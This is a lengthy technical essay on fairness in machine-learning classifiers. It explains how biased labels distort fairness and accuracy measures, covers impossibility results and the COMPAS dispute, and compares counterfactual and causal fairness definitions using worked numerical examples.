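Suppose 400 people in a group would repay a loan and a bank accepts 200 of them, so the real acceptance rate among good borrowers is 50%. If the bank's estimates identify only 50 good borrowers among the people it refused, it will count 250 good borrowers in total and measure a rate of 80%. If the bank undercounts good borrowers more in one group than in another, it can measure equal rates where the real ones differ.

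### Why calibration and equalized odds clash

The engineering firm's classifier is calibrated but fails equalized odds, and no amount of tuning would make it fully satisfy both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this for scores in general in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Their version of equalized odds, which they call balance, requires people with a positive label to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people with a negative label.

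The proof takes a few lines. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of people with a positive label, and *x* the average of those with a negative label. Then

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p,

which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. But in the two-group example, the right side is 1 for A (500 qualified applicants and 500 others) and 1/3 for B (250 qualified applicants and 750 others). The requirements are compatible only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

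Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a matching formula for yes-or-no decisions. It uses the positive predictive value, or PPV, which is the share of accepted people who have a positive label:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × true positive rate.

In the example, the PPV is 89% for A (400 of 450) and 73% for B (200 of 275). A manager who looked only at accepted applicants would see that those from B were less often qualified, and might start to trust the classifier less when it accepted someone from B. To raise B's PPV to 89% and still accept 80% of those labelled qualified, the classifier would have to cut B's false positive rate from 10% to 3.3%. Unqualified applicants from A would then be three times as likely to be accepted as unqualified applicants from B.

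Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were accurate. In the Broward County, Florida, data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so an imperfect tool that met Northpointe's standard could not also have equal error rates for the two groups.

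Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) show in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that if a classifier satisfies equalized odds, the gap in selection rates between groups equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by the difference between the classifier's true and false positive rates. In the example, the gap is 0.25 × 0.7, or 17.5 percentage points. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

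All of these results take the recorded base rates as given. If biased assessors recorded half of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, A and B actually have the same base rate, and the fairness definitions conflict only when measured against the records. Measured against real qualifications, the classifier that accepts 80% of qualified people and 10% of the others would then satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds and have the same PPV in both groups. Chouldechova raises the same doubt about COMPAS. Courts and police record who gets caught, and according to the FBI figures she cites, police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the gap between 51% and 39% may misstate the difference in reoffending.

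### Accuracy measured against a biased record

Researchers often describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because adjusting a classifier for fairness usually lowers its measured accuracy. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object that in much of this work, researchers accept that labels are biased but still measure accuracy against them. Where a label is wrong, they write, "misclassification is in fact the correct thing to do". *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off false for the same reason.

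Cooper and Abrams use the example of Black applicants who appear in the data as likely defaulters because redlining led lenders to refuse them loans. The example fits a model trained on past lending decisions better than one trained on repayment, since lenders usually have no repayment records for people they turned down.

Suppose biased assessors in the two-group example missed half of B's qualified applicants at random. Comparing the original classifier with the one that treats actually qualified applicants in both groups alike shows how large the distortion can be.

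| Classifier | Accepted from B | Accuracy against the labels | Accuracy against real qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds on the labels | 275 | 86.25% | 76.25% |
| Equal treatment of the really qualified | 450 | 77.5% | 85% |

The fairer classifier raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points, but a company that saw only the labels would conclude that accuracy had fallen by almost nine. If unequal schooling explains B's lower base rate instead, the labels are right and accuracy really does fall. The company cannot tell from measured accuracy which situation it is in.

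Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. They used 856 school records that contain both people's guesses about how pupils would do and the pupils' actual results. They trained models on the guesses and applied several methods for increasing fairness. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses but more accurate when judged against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results. The data set is small, and school results may themselves be biased. Data with both kinds of label are rare, so nobody knows how common such reversals are.

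Biased labels can also distort measures of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately damaged the labels for models that trace the outlines of objects in images. On one set of photographs, increasing the damage from 50% to 75% reduced the gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the damaged labels, but increased it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the undamaged ones. A developer with only the damaged labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

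### Where recorded outcomes deserve trust

Biased labels are most serious when the label is someone's opinion. Bargh and colleagues distinguish records of what people did, such as whether they repaid a loan on time, from records of what others decided about them, such as past hiring decisions. They consider outcome-based definitions realistic for repayment but advise caution with hiring decisions.

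If the outcomes are reliable and differ between groups, ignoring the difference can harm the people a fairness rule selects. In an invented example from Bargh and colleagues, 2,000 of a bank's 6,000 experienced workers would repay a mortgage on time, compared with 200 of its 2,000 younger workers. The bank preselects 30% of each group, which satisfies demographic parity, and its selection includes 70% of those in each group who would repay, which satisfies equal opportunity. But 77% of the younger workers it selects (460 of 600) would not repay on time, compared with 22% of the experienced workers (400 of 1,800). If the bank lent to everyone it selected, most of the younger borrowers would fall behind. Equalized odds would have ruled out this selection because it requires equal false positive rates, and here the rate is 26% for younger workers and 10% for experienced ones.

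Hiring can raise the same concern. If unequal schooling left group B with 250 qualified applicants, a company that accepted 450 people from B to match group A would have to take at least 200 who could not yet do the job. Without training, many of them might soon lose their jobs, and a later model might learn from the bad reviews on their records.

Equalized odds is therefore useful for checking whether a model adds its own errors to reliable records. A bank that finds its model misses good borrowers twice as often in one group as in another can respond, for example by collecting better information about that group. But the check does not show whether discrimination reduced the number of good borrowers, as it may have done in the case of Darnell, whose employers underpaid him. If unfairly low pay causes a borrower to default, the bank's file will still correctly record the default.

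Repayment records that cover only one bank's customers have the gap that Kallus and Zhou describe, even if the records are reliable. The credit data that Hardt and colleagues used partly avoid this gap because they include debts to many lenders, and someone refused by one lender may have repaid another.

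## Assumptions about the gap between recorded and true merit

A company that cannot tell whether biased assessors or underfunded schools lowered group B's base rate still has to choose a fairness rule. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) argues that any choice of rule depends on an assumption about how records relate to the qualities they are meant to measure. Researchers often leave this assumption unstated, which makes their proposals hard to compare.

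### Three spaces

Friedler and colleagues describe a decision as a path through three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities a decision maker wants to judge, the observed space contains what they can record, and the decision space contains the outcomes. In their main example, a college wants applicants with grit, or perseverance towards a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college uses a questionnaire score. Similarly, an employer may want to know how well applicants understand a job but have only their years of experience on file.

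Each space has a measure of how far apart two people are, whether in grit, recorded scores or outcomes. Friedler and colleagues use the term structural bias for cases where recording distorts the distances between groups more than those within groups. Their example is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Research they cite found that its verbal questions work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of those students' ability.

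### Two assumptions about the truth

One assumption is "what you see is what you get". For two people *p* and *q*, let *d* be the distance between their true qualities and *d̂* the distance between their records. The assumption is that for every pair of people,

|d(p, q) − d̂(p, q)| ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number, such as 0.01.

The other is "we're all equal". It concerns only the construct space, and holds that for every pair of groups *A* and *B*,

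W(A, B) < ε.

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in people's true qualities that would make one group's distribution match the other's. If the gap in the records is larger than this, the excess must come from distortion.

Both are simpler when the quality is a yes or a no. Write *T* for whether a person is really qualified and *Y* for the label, as before. If records match the truth, *T* = *Y* for everyone. If the groups are equal in truth,

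P(T = 1 | G = A) = P(T = 1 | G = B).

Both assumptions can be false at once. In the two-group example, if B really had 350 qualified applicants instead of the recorded 250, the records would be wrong, but B would still have fewer than A's 500.

If records match the truth, a decision maker can treat similar people alike by treating similar records alike, which computer scientists call individual fairness. Even then, a yes-or-no decision cannot be completely fair in this sense, because any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical. The main argument for demographic parity is that, if the groups are equal in true merit, it stops the distortion in the records from reaching the decisions. Under the same assumption, the objection by Hardt and colleagues that parity rules out perfect prediction does not hold, because a perfect prediction of *T* would select equal shares of both groups.

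No method works under both assumptions. Suppose A's true average on some skill is 70 and B's is 60, but a biased test records them as 70 and 50. A rule that follows the records will treat the groups as 20 points apart, twice the real difference. A rule that forces the groups' results to match will ignore the real difference of 10 points, and some members of A will lose places to less skilled members of B. No one can tell from the recorded scores alone which of these errors a rule is making.

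Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that individual fairness can also correct for distortion in recorded merit. If a college believes that disadvantage lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from another. A rejected applicant who complains of losing to someone with a lower score is then in effect disputing the college's 100-point estimate.

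There is little evidence for such estimates. Cooper and Abrams note that work relying on the three-space explanation rarely, if ever, supports it with data. Some of the better evidence that groups are in fact equal comes from studies of crime. Blum and Stangl cite research showing that different groups commit certain offences at similar rates, but police arrest them for those offences at very different rates.

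### A limit on how much a model may widen a gap

Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, build a criterion on the same model. They say that a classifier amplifies disparity if the gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in true qualification:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B)| > |P(T = 1 | A) − P(T = 1 | B)|.

Yeom and Tschantz think a good fairness test should rule out amplification of disparities and still allow a perfect classifier. Demographic parity does both if the groups have equal true merit, and equalized odds does both if the records are accurate. Equal predictive value, the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, does not prevent amplification under either assumption. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model can meet this standard while accepting almost everyone from one group and almost nobody from the other.

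They also work out what happens when the assumption is wrong. Under demographic parity, a classifier's average accuracy across the two groups can be at most 1 minus half the true gap. If B really has 250 qualified applicants and A has 500, the gap is 25 percentage points and the maximum average accuracy is 87.5%. Equalized odds doesn't impose this limit, but a classifier that satisfies it can still amplify disparity if the records are biased.

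Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption is often exactly true, so they introduce a number α for the share of the recorded gap that is real. Their definition then allows a gap in selection rates of at most α times the recorded gap. The classifier in the two-group example, which satisfies equalized odds, has a selection-rate gap of 17.5 points.

| Really qualified in B | α | Largest gap in selection rates allowed | Does the classifier amplify disparity? |
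|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 25 points | No |
| 350 | 0.6 | 15 points | Yes |
| 500 | 0 | 0 points | Yes |

Setting α too low limits how accurate the classifier can be, while setting it too high may lead the company to approve a classifier that amplifies disparity. Yeom and Tschantz suggest choosing α through social research and public dialogue.

A model can pass this test and still be badly unfair. If half of each group is qualified, a classifier could accept every qualified person in group A and every unqualified person in group B, and the selection rates would match. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate but don't take a pass as proof of fairness.

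### Reweighting the labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to train a classifier on the unknown fair labels. They assume that these labels satisfy a chosen fairness definition. They also assume that the people who assigned the recorded labels wanted to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the fair ones as the amount of bias allows. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

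For demographic parity, these assumptions imply that one multiplier corrects everybody in a group:

fair odds of a positive label = recorded odds × e^λ.

The algorithm finds λ by trial:

1. Set λ to zero, give every file the same weight and train a classifier.
2. Compare the group's selection rate with the rate for everyone.
3. If the group's rate is lower, raise λ. If it is higher, lower λ.
4. Give each of the group's positive examples the weight e^λ / (1 + e^λ) and each negative example the weight 1 / (1 + e^λ).
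5. Train again with these weights, and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the algorithm produces a multiplier of 3 for group B. Positive examples get a weight of 0.75 and negative examples 0.25, so B's 250 positive labels count as much in total as its 750 negative ones. An applicant whose recorded chance of being qualified was 0.4 has odds of 2 to 3. Tripling those odds gives 2 to 1, or a chance of 0.67. A recorded chance of 0.1 becomes 0.25.

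Jiang and Nachum tried the method on five standard data sets. On one, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the violation of demographic parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. They counted errors against the original labels, so this result cannot show whether the model's predictions came closer to the truth.

Their other experiment can. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits to "2". Ordinary training on the altered labels produced a model that classified 88.2% of the test images correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved by training on the correct labels. But they had told the algorithm that "2" should make up 10% of the answers, which was the true rate. A company that reweights its files to make two groups equally qualified usually doesn't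 know the true rates and is assuming that they are equal.

The algorithm will apply the same multiplier even if the labels are accurate and B's lower base rate comes from worse schools. In that case, it will raise a correct forecast of 0.4 to 0.67, which is too high.

The single multiplier is also only approximate when labels are wrong at random. If assessors missed half of B's qualified applicants by chance, an applicant with a 0.8 chance of being qualified would have a 0.4 chance of being recorded as qualified, and one with a 0.2 chance would have a 0.1 chance. Tripling the recorded odds raises these chances to 0.67 and 0.25. Both are still wrong, but a cutoff of 1/2 would accept the stronger applicant and reject the weaker one, as the true chances would.

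### Why equal opportunity can repair a classifier

Blum and Stangl show that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from mislabelled data. Their model also assumes a form of equality, which is that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group.

Suppose the best classifier would accept 100 people from A and 100 from B, and 80 of each 100 are really qualified. Assessors mislabel half of B's 80 as unqualified, which leaves 40 positive labels and 60 negative ones. A model trained to make as few errors as possible will reject all 100 people from B, because this reduces its measured errors from 60 to 40. Under equal opportunity, it would have to reject A's 100 as well, which would raise its errors on A from 20 to 80, so it makes fewer measured errors overall by accepting everyone in both sets.

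This protection has a limit. If the assessors mislabel 90% of B's qualified people, only 8 of its 100 have a positive label, and rejecting them saves 84 errors. That outweighs the 60 extra errors in A, so the model rejects everyone in both groups. If A is twice as large as B, rejecting A's members adds 120 errors, and no amount of mislabelling in B can outweigh that. Blum and Stangl's general condition for mislabelled data is

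(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Here *r* is B's share of the population, η is the best classifier's error rate, and ν is the share of B's qualified people whom assessors mislabel. The condition is exact because whenever the left side is negative, rejecting everybody produces fewer measured errors than the best classifier.

The assumption of equality also matters. Suppose the best classifier accepts half of group A and a quarter of group B, and is wrong about 20% of the people it accepts and 20% of those it rejects in each group. It then accepts 80% of A's qualified people but only 57% of B's, so it would violate equal opportunity even if every label were correct.

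Files can also leave people out. If half of B's qualified people are missing at random, equal opportunity and equalized odds still work under a similar condition, but demographic parity fails if a company enforces it among the people on file. Suppose half of each group is really qualified and the best classifier makes no mistakes. It would accept half of the people on file from A but only a third of those from B, which violates parity.

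Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity has similar problems with mislabelled files, but their argument is weaker in this case. If nobody is missing from the data, the best classifier in their setup accepts equal shares of both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity.

Blum and Stangl also prove that reweighting can recover the best classifier from files with either mislabelled or missing people. It can fail if the files have both. Suppose B has 250 qualified and 750 unqualified people. Two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the files, and assessors have mislabelled half of the qualified people. The files then contain 500 people, 125 of them with positive labels. This share, 25%, equals B's true base rate, so an algorithm that reweights B to match that rate will change nothing. Equal opportunity can still recover the best classifier here.

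### Estimating the distortion

Mislabelling qualified members of a disadvantaged group does more damage than removing members of the group from the training data, according to experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025). Even a low rate of mislabelling could noticeably affect fairness, so it makes sense to measure mislabelling first.

In *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), the analyst expresses the distortion in the labels as probabilities, such as the chance that a qualified person in a given group received a negative label. The analyst can take these probabilities from expert knowledge or estimate them from a small set of cases that have both a biased and an unbiased label.

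A rough estimate of α can be enough to show that a classifier amplifies disparity. Suppose the company in the two-group example gives a work test to a random 100 of the 750 people in B whom assessors labelled unqualified. The examiners do not know anyone's group, and 20 people pass. Allowing for chance, the pass rate among all 750 is probably between 12% and 28%, so B has between 340 and 460 qualified applicants. If the other labels are right, the true gap between the groups is between 4 and 16 points. The classifier's gap of 17.5 points is above that range, so the company can conclude that the classifier amplifies disparity.

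Without such a check, a developer who closes the measured gap between groups could widen the real one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* found that damaged labels can either exaggerate the gap or hide it, depending on the kind of damage.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) changes the features instead of estimating the errors. The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then raised men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowered women's by the same amount. They trained models on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. They left out the applicants' recorded gender, but another model could infer it from the embeddings almost perfectly.

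To measure the bias that the models had learned, Islev and colleagues created male and female versions of each application and compared their predicted scores. They show that

bias in predictions = bias when trained on true scores + 2b × 0.912.

The factor 0.912 measures how strongly the change of gender showed up in the embeddings. When trained on the true scores, the model favoured women by 0.67 points, so with *b* = 1 it would favour men by about 1.15 points. With *b* = 2.5, a programme that admitted the top 20% would take almost no women.

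The preference for women appeared although nobody had tampered with those scores. Islev and colleagues think the embeddings missed some relevant qualities correlated with gender, so the model used gender as a substitute. They suggest that this could also explain why a hiring tool at Amazon marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which most people blame on biased hiring records.

One proposed method replaces the embeddings with hundreds of items that experts consider relevant, such as past coursework and work experience. A language model scores each application on every item, and the classifier uses only those scores. This reduced the gaps between men and women and improved the quality of the admitted group. A company can use the method without knowing how biased its labels are, but it has to trust the items. If a referee undervalues women, an item based on the reference letter may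 still carry that bias.

### Equal potential or equal skill

"We're all equal" can mean that groups have the same abilities now or that they were born with the same potential. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge both readings but use a single assumption for both because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that this hides where a gap arose. They add a potential space before the construct space. What they call "life's bias", which includes differences in schooling and family income, affects how far people turn potential into ability. Measurement bias affects how well records capture that ability.

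If underfunded schools taught group B's applicants less, the groups could still plausibly have equal potential, but their present skills would differ. Demographic parity would then select people partly for what they could have learned at better schools, rather than correct an error in the records, and this would need a separate moral argument.

The company's choice of α also depends on whether it wants to judge present skill or potential. α is 1 for present skill, because the whole recorded gap is then real, and 0 for potential. The labels are the same in both cases. A work test could check the claim about skill, but it couldn't show what an applicant would have learned at another school.

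Potential is a more reasonable basis for selection when the selector can develop it. A university with three or four years to teach its students, or an employer with a long training scheme, can give potential much more weight than a hospital that needs a surgeon next week.

Binns thinks demographic parity may be appropriate when unjust structures explain most of a gap, even if those structures also affect how people perform after selection. Hertweck and colleagues consider a similar rule, which requires equal selection rates exactly when injustice or mismeasurement caused the differences between groups. They reject it as a universal rule because of two counterexamples. They think that knowing how a gap arose before it was measured is not enough to determine what a fair selection would be.

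Assuming equality may also underestimate an under-represented group. Binns mentions that its members may be more qualified than everyone else once an analyst has fully accounted for structural bias. This could happen if women had to be better than men to get far enough to apply. Demographic parity would then select too few women.

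## Causal definitions that ask what history changed

Causal definitions of fairness require a company to explain how one group came to have weaker records, which it doesn't have to do when it only assumes that two groups have equal potential. The explanation usually includes a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For the applicants from underfunded schools, the arrows might run from group to school funding to skill to label. Each variable also has an equation, which calculates its value from the variables that point to it and from background variables, which represent everything else that makes one person differ from another. An analyst can use the equations to work out how changing one value would affect everything further along the arrows.

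### The formula and its three steps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction about a person should be the same in a modelled world where the person's protected trait had been different. Write *U* for the person's background variables, and Ŷ(B, U) for the prediction the person would receive as a member of group B. For a member of group A with features *x*, counterfactual fairness requires that

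P(Ŷ(A, U) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(B, U) = y | X = x, G = A)

for every possible prediction *y*. Both sides are about the same person. The features *x* serve as evidence about that person's background, and they may change when the group changes. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background variables from their recorded features and group.
2. Change the protected trait, but keep the background variables and all the other equations as they are.
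3. Recompute the features, and then the prediction.

Suppose that on a test, members of A score 70 + *U* and members of B score 60 + *U*. A woman from B scores 68, so her *U* is 8, and as a member of A she would have scored 78. An employer with a cutoff of 75 rejects her but would have accepted her as a member of A, which violates counterfactual fairness. A cutoff on *U* would treat her the same in either group. In general, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected trait does not affect.

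Equal acceptance rates do not ensure that group membership has no effect on individual decisions. Suppose a classifier would accept half of all applicants only if they belonged to group A, and the other half only if they belonged to group B. The two groups would have equal acceptance rates, but changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision.

Deleting the protected trait can also make a fair prediction impossible. Kusner and colleagues imagine a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If belonging to that race adds 2 points to a driver's preference for red, a member and a non-member who are equally aggressive might score 5 and 3. A car insurer that knows only about the cars will charge the first driver more. An insurer that also knows each driver's race can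 subtract the 2 points and charge both the same.

Race has no effect on accidents in that example, but the definition has more radical consequences where a protected trait does affect the outcome. Kusner and colleagues describe a lender whose applicants include qualified people who are more likely to default because prejudiced employers refused to hire them. A perfect forecast would satisfy equalized odds but violate counterfactual fairness, because some of the borrowers who default would have had jobs, and repaid, if they had been of another race. The lender may instead use applicants' qualifications, which race does not affect in this model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at rates that don't match the real chances of success.

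### First-year grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried the definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It records each student's race, sex, college grades, first-year law school grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The task was to predict first-year grades from the information available when a student applied.

The law school example in "Counterfactual Fairness" is based on the belief that social factors linked to race and sex had biased college grades, LSAT scores and first-year law school grades. No recorded academic feature was therefore safe to use directly, so the predictions had to rely on estimates of unrecorded factors that influenced those grades and scores.

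Their first model assumes an unobserved quality, which they call knowledge. College grades, for example, follow the equation

grades = b + w₁ × knowledge + w₂ × race + w₃ × sex + noise.

LSAT scores and first-year grades have similar equations. The model estimates each student's knowledge from their grades and LSAT score, adjusting for race and sex, then predicts first-year grades from that estimate alone.

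The other model, which has no named hidden quality, predicts each student's college grades and LSAT score from race and sex only. It keeps the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. If a student scores 160 on the LSAT and the prediction for her race and sex is 152, her residual is +8. A student who scores 163 when the prediction is 160 has a residual of +3. The model then predicts first-year grades from the residuals.

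Kusner and colleagues compared both models with two ordinary ones on the 20% of students they had held out for testing. They measured accuracy using root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Residual | Residuals of college grades and LSAT | 0.918 |
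| Knowledge | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The residual model's error is about 5% higher than the full model's, and the knowledge model's is about 6% higher. But Kusner and colleagues consider the first-year grades biased too, so the models may lose some accuracy because they no longer reproduce that bias.

They also simulated what the two ordinary models would predict for each student if the student's race or sex had been different. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, the full model's more than the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had a weak effect on grades and LSAT scores in the fitted equations. The simulation assumed the knowledge model was correct, so its results depend on that model and cannot confirm it.

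The knowledge model assumes that knowledge is distributed the same way in every race and sex. That assumption fits what Hertweck and colleagues call potential better than it fits knowledge in the everyday sense, so the model contains a version of "we're all equal". Kusner and colleagues show that when an analyst can calculate the background variables exactly, as in the residual model, a predictor that relies on them also satisfies demographic parity. The predictor goes further than parity, which doesn't determine which members of each group a school should admit.

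### Routes that a model may or may not use

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of the protected trait, which is sometimes too much. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex, for which a diagnostic model should take the patient's sex into account.

Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are a more contested example. In 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Within each department the rates were about equal, but women applied more often to the most selective departments. In a causal graph, sex affects choice of department, which affects admission. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider the effect of sex through department choice "not unfair". Their definition requires a prediction to stay the same when the protected trait is changed only along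 the paths that someone has judged unfair.

When a variable lay on an unfair route, earlier methods discarded information about the individual. Chiappa and Gillam instead subtract only the part of the variable's value that came along that route.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college admissions graph in which this choice matters. Race affects a student's educational opportunities. Better opportunities improve academic preparation, which raises test scores, and can also raise scores directly, for instance through test coaching. Suppose (with invented figures) that members of group B score 10 points lower on average, with 6 points due to weaker preparation and 4 to less coaching. One applicant from B scores 60.

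| Routes the college forbids | Score it uses for her |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Coaching | 64 |
| Coaching and preparation | 70 |

Every row uses the same data and graph. A college that wants to know how well prepared she is now will use 64, while one that wants to make up for unequal schooling will use 70. History enters the definition through the choice of which routes to forbid, because each forbidden route is a past disadvantage that the college has decided not to hold against her. The graph can show how much each route contributed, but someone still has to judge which contributions were unjust, as with the test Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti proposed.

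People who accept the same graph can disagree about which routes to allow. Kusner and colleagues would allow the route through department at Berkeley, reasoning that applicants choose freely where to apply. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, call this a "judgement call". They quote the original study of the admissions data, which concluded that women "are shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that are more crowded and less well funded. Anyone persuaded by that conclusion has a reason to forbid the route.

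### A fair rule that becomes a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that these definitions can hurt the people they are meant to help. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that sees only race and test scores. Under counterfactual fairness, the college had to admit every applicant with the same probability, however well prepared they were. Forbidding only the influence of race through coaching had the same result.

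To see why, suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90% chance. If her race had been different, she might have had any of a range of test scores, and her chance of admission averaged over those scores must also be 90%. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, everyone in the other group with one of those scores must have a chance of exactly 90%. If every score is possible, that means everyone in the other group. The same comparison then gives everyone in her own group a 90% chance too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, the college could select by age but still not by test score.

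The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount. In the example with a 10-point gap, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness with cutoffs of 70 for A and 60 for B. The law school residual model assumes such a fixed shift. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect these cases to be rare, because race probably affects people's scores differently.

They also prove a broader result: for almost every possible population, under fairly mild conditions, a college that follows one of these definitions could have had both a more diverse class and more graduates by setting a separate cutoff for each group with those goals in mind. This is a strong objection to the definitions for a college that mainly wants diversity and graduates. It has less force against an applicant who says that a decision about her shouldn't depend on what racism did to her score, since her complaint isn't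 about the makeup of the class or the number of graduates.

### What the data cannot confirm

All of these calculations require someone to supply a graph and equations. Kusner and colleagues concede that the equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

Take the engineering firm, where 300 of the 500 male applicants and 100 of the 500 female applicants had an unbroken work record. A counterfactually fair classifier would need to know how many of the 400 women with gaps would have had an unbroken record as men. Here are two possible models:

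- One background variable, such as attachment to work, ranks the applicants of each sex. The top 60% of men and the top 20% of women have unbroken records. In this model, 200 of the 400 women would have had an unbroken record as men, and so would all 100 women who already have one.
- Luck decides separately what each person's record would be as a man and as a woman. In this model, 240 of the 400 women would have had an unbroken record as men, but 40 of the 100 women who already have one would have had gaps.

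Both models produce identical files. No experiment could show which model is correct, because nobody lives the same life as both a man and a woman.

The arrows can be just as uncertain. Loftus and colleagues consider records of police stops in which race predicts whether the person stopped is carrying drugs. Race may affect drug use, for instance through poverty. Or race and drug use may be unrelated in the population but linked among the people stopped, because officers choose whom to stop partly by race and partly by something they don't record that does predict drugs. The records alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

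Kusner and colleagues treat a causal model as a conjecture that analysts should revise when someone measures a previously hidden variable. Loftus and colleagues add that writing assumptions as equations lets others criticise them. This is an advantage over methods that leave similar assumptions unstated, but it does little to help an applicant whom a school rejected because of a mistaken causal graph.

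Another response is to check many graphs. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério et al., 2026) describes a method that repeatedly searches the data for graphs consistent with what experts know, then reports how much the fairness results vary between them. But the method assumes there are no hidden variables, which would rule out the law school knowledge model. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) mentions two more approaches from the same year. One weights each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, and the other groups variables into clusters so that fewer arrows are in doubt.

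### The law school data again, in 2026

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, developed a way to adjust a finished model without retraining it. They assume that each student has an underlying ability that does not depend on race, and that an analyst can infer it from the records. The method has three steps:

1. Sort students into bands of similar estimated ability.
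2. Within each band, rank each student's predicted grade among students of the same race.
3. Replace the prediction with an average of the predictions at that rank in each race, weighted by the size of the groups.

Suppose the middle prediction in one band is 2.8 for Black students and 3.0 for White students, and 10% of all students are Black. The middle student in each group then gets 2.98. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to turn one distribution into another with as little change as possible.

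The researchers tested the method on the Black and White students in the law school survey. They estimated ability both with Kusner and colleagues' causal equations and with a neural network. A value of 1 in the table matches the unadjusted model, so the errors are not comparable with those in the original study. Unfairness is the difference between the predictions for Black and White students with the same estimated ability.

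| Ability estimate and method | Error | Unfairness | Overall gap between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations: ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Equations: demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.0880 | 0.0046 |
| Equations: new method | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Network: ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Network: demographic parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| Network: new method | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

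With the causal equations, the new method removed about 99% of the measured unfairness and raised the error by 5.4%. It was nearly as accurate as enforcing demographic parity and left about a tenth as much unfairness. With the neural network, it removed 80% of the unfairness and hardly affected accuracy, but left 77% of the overall gap between the races.

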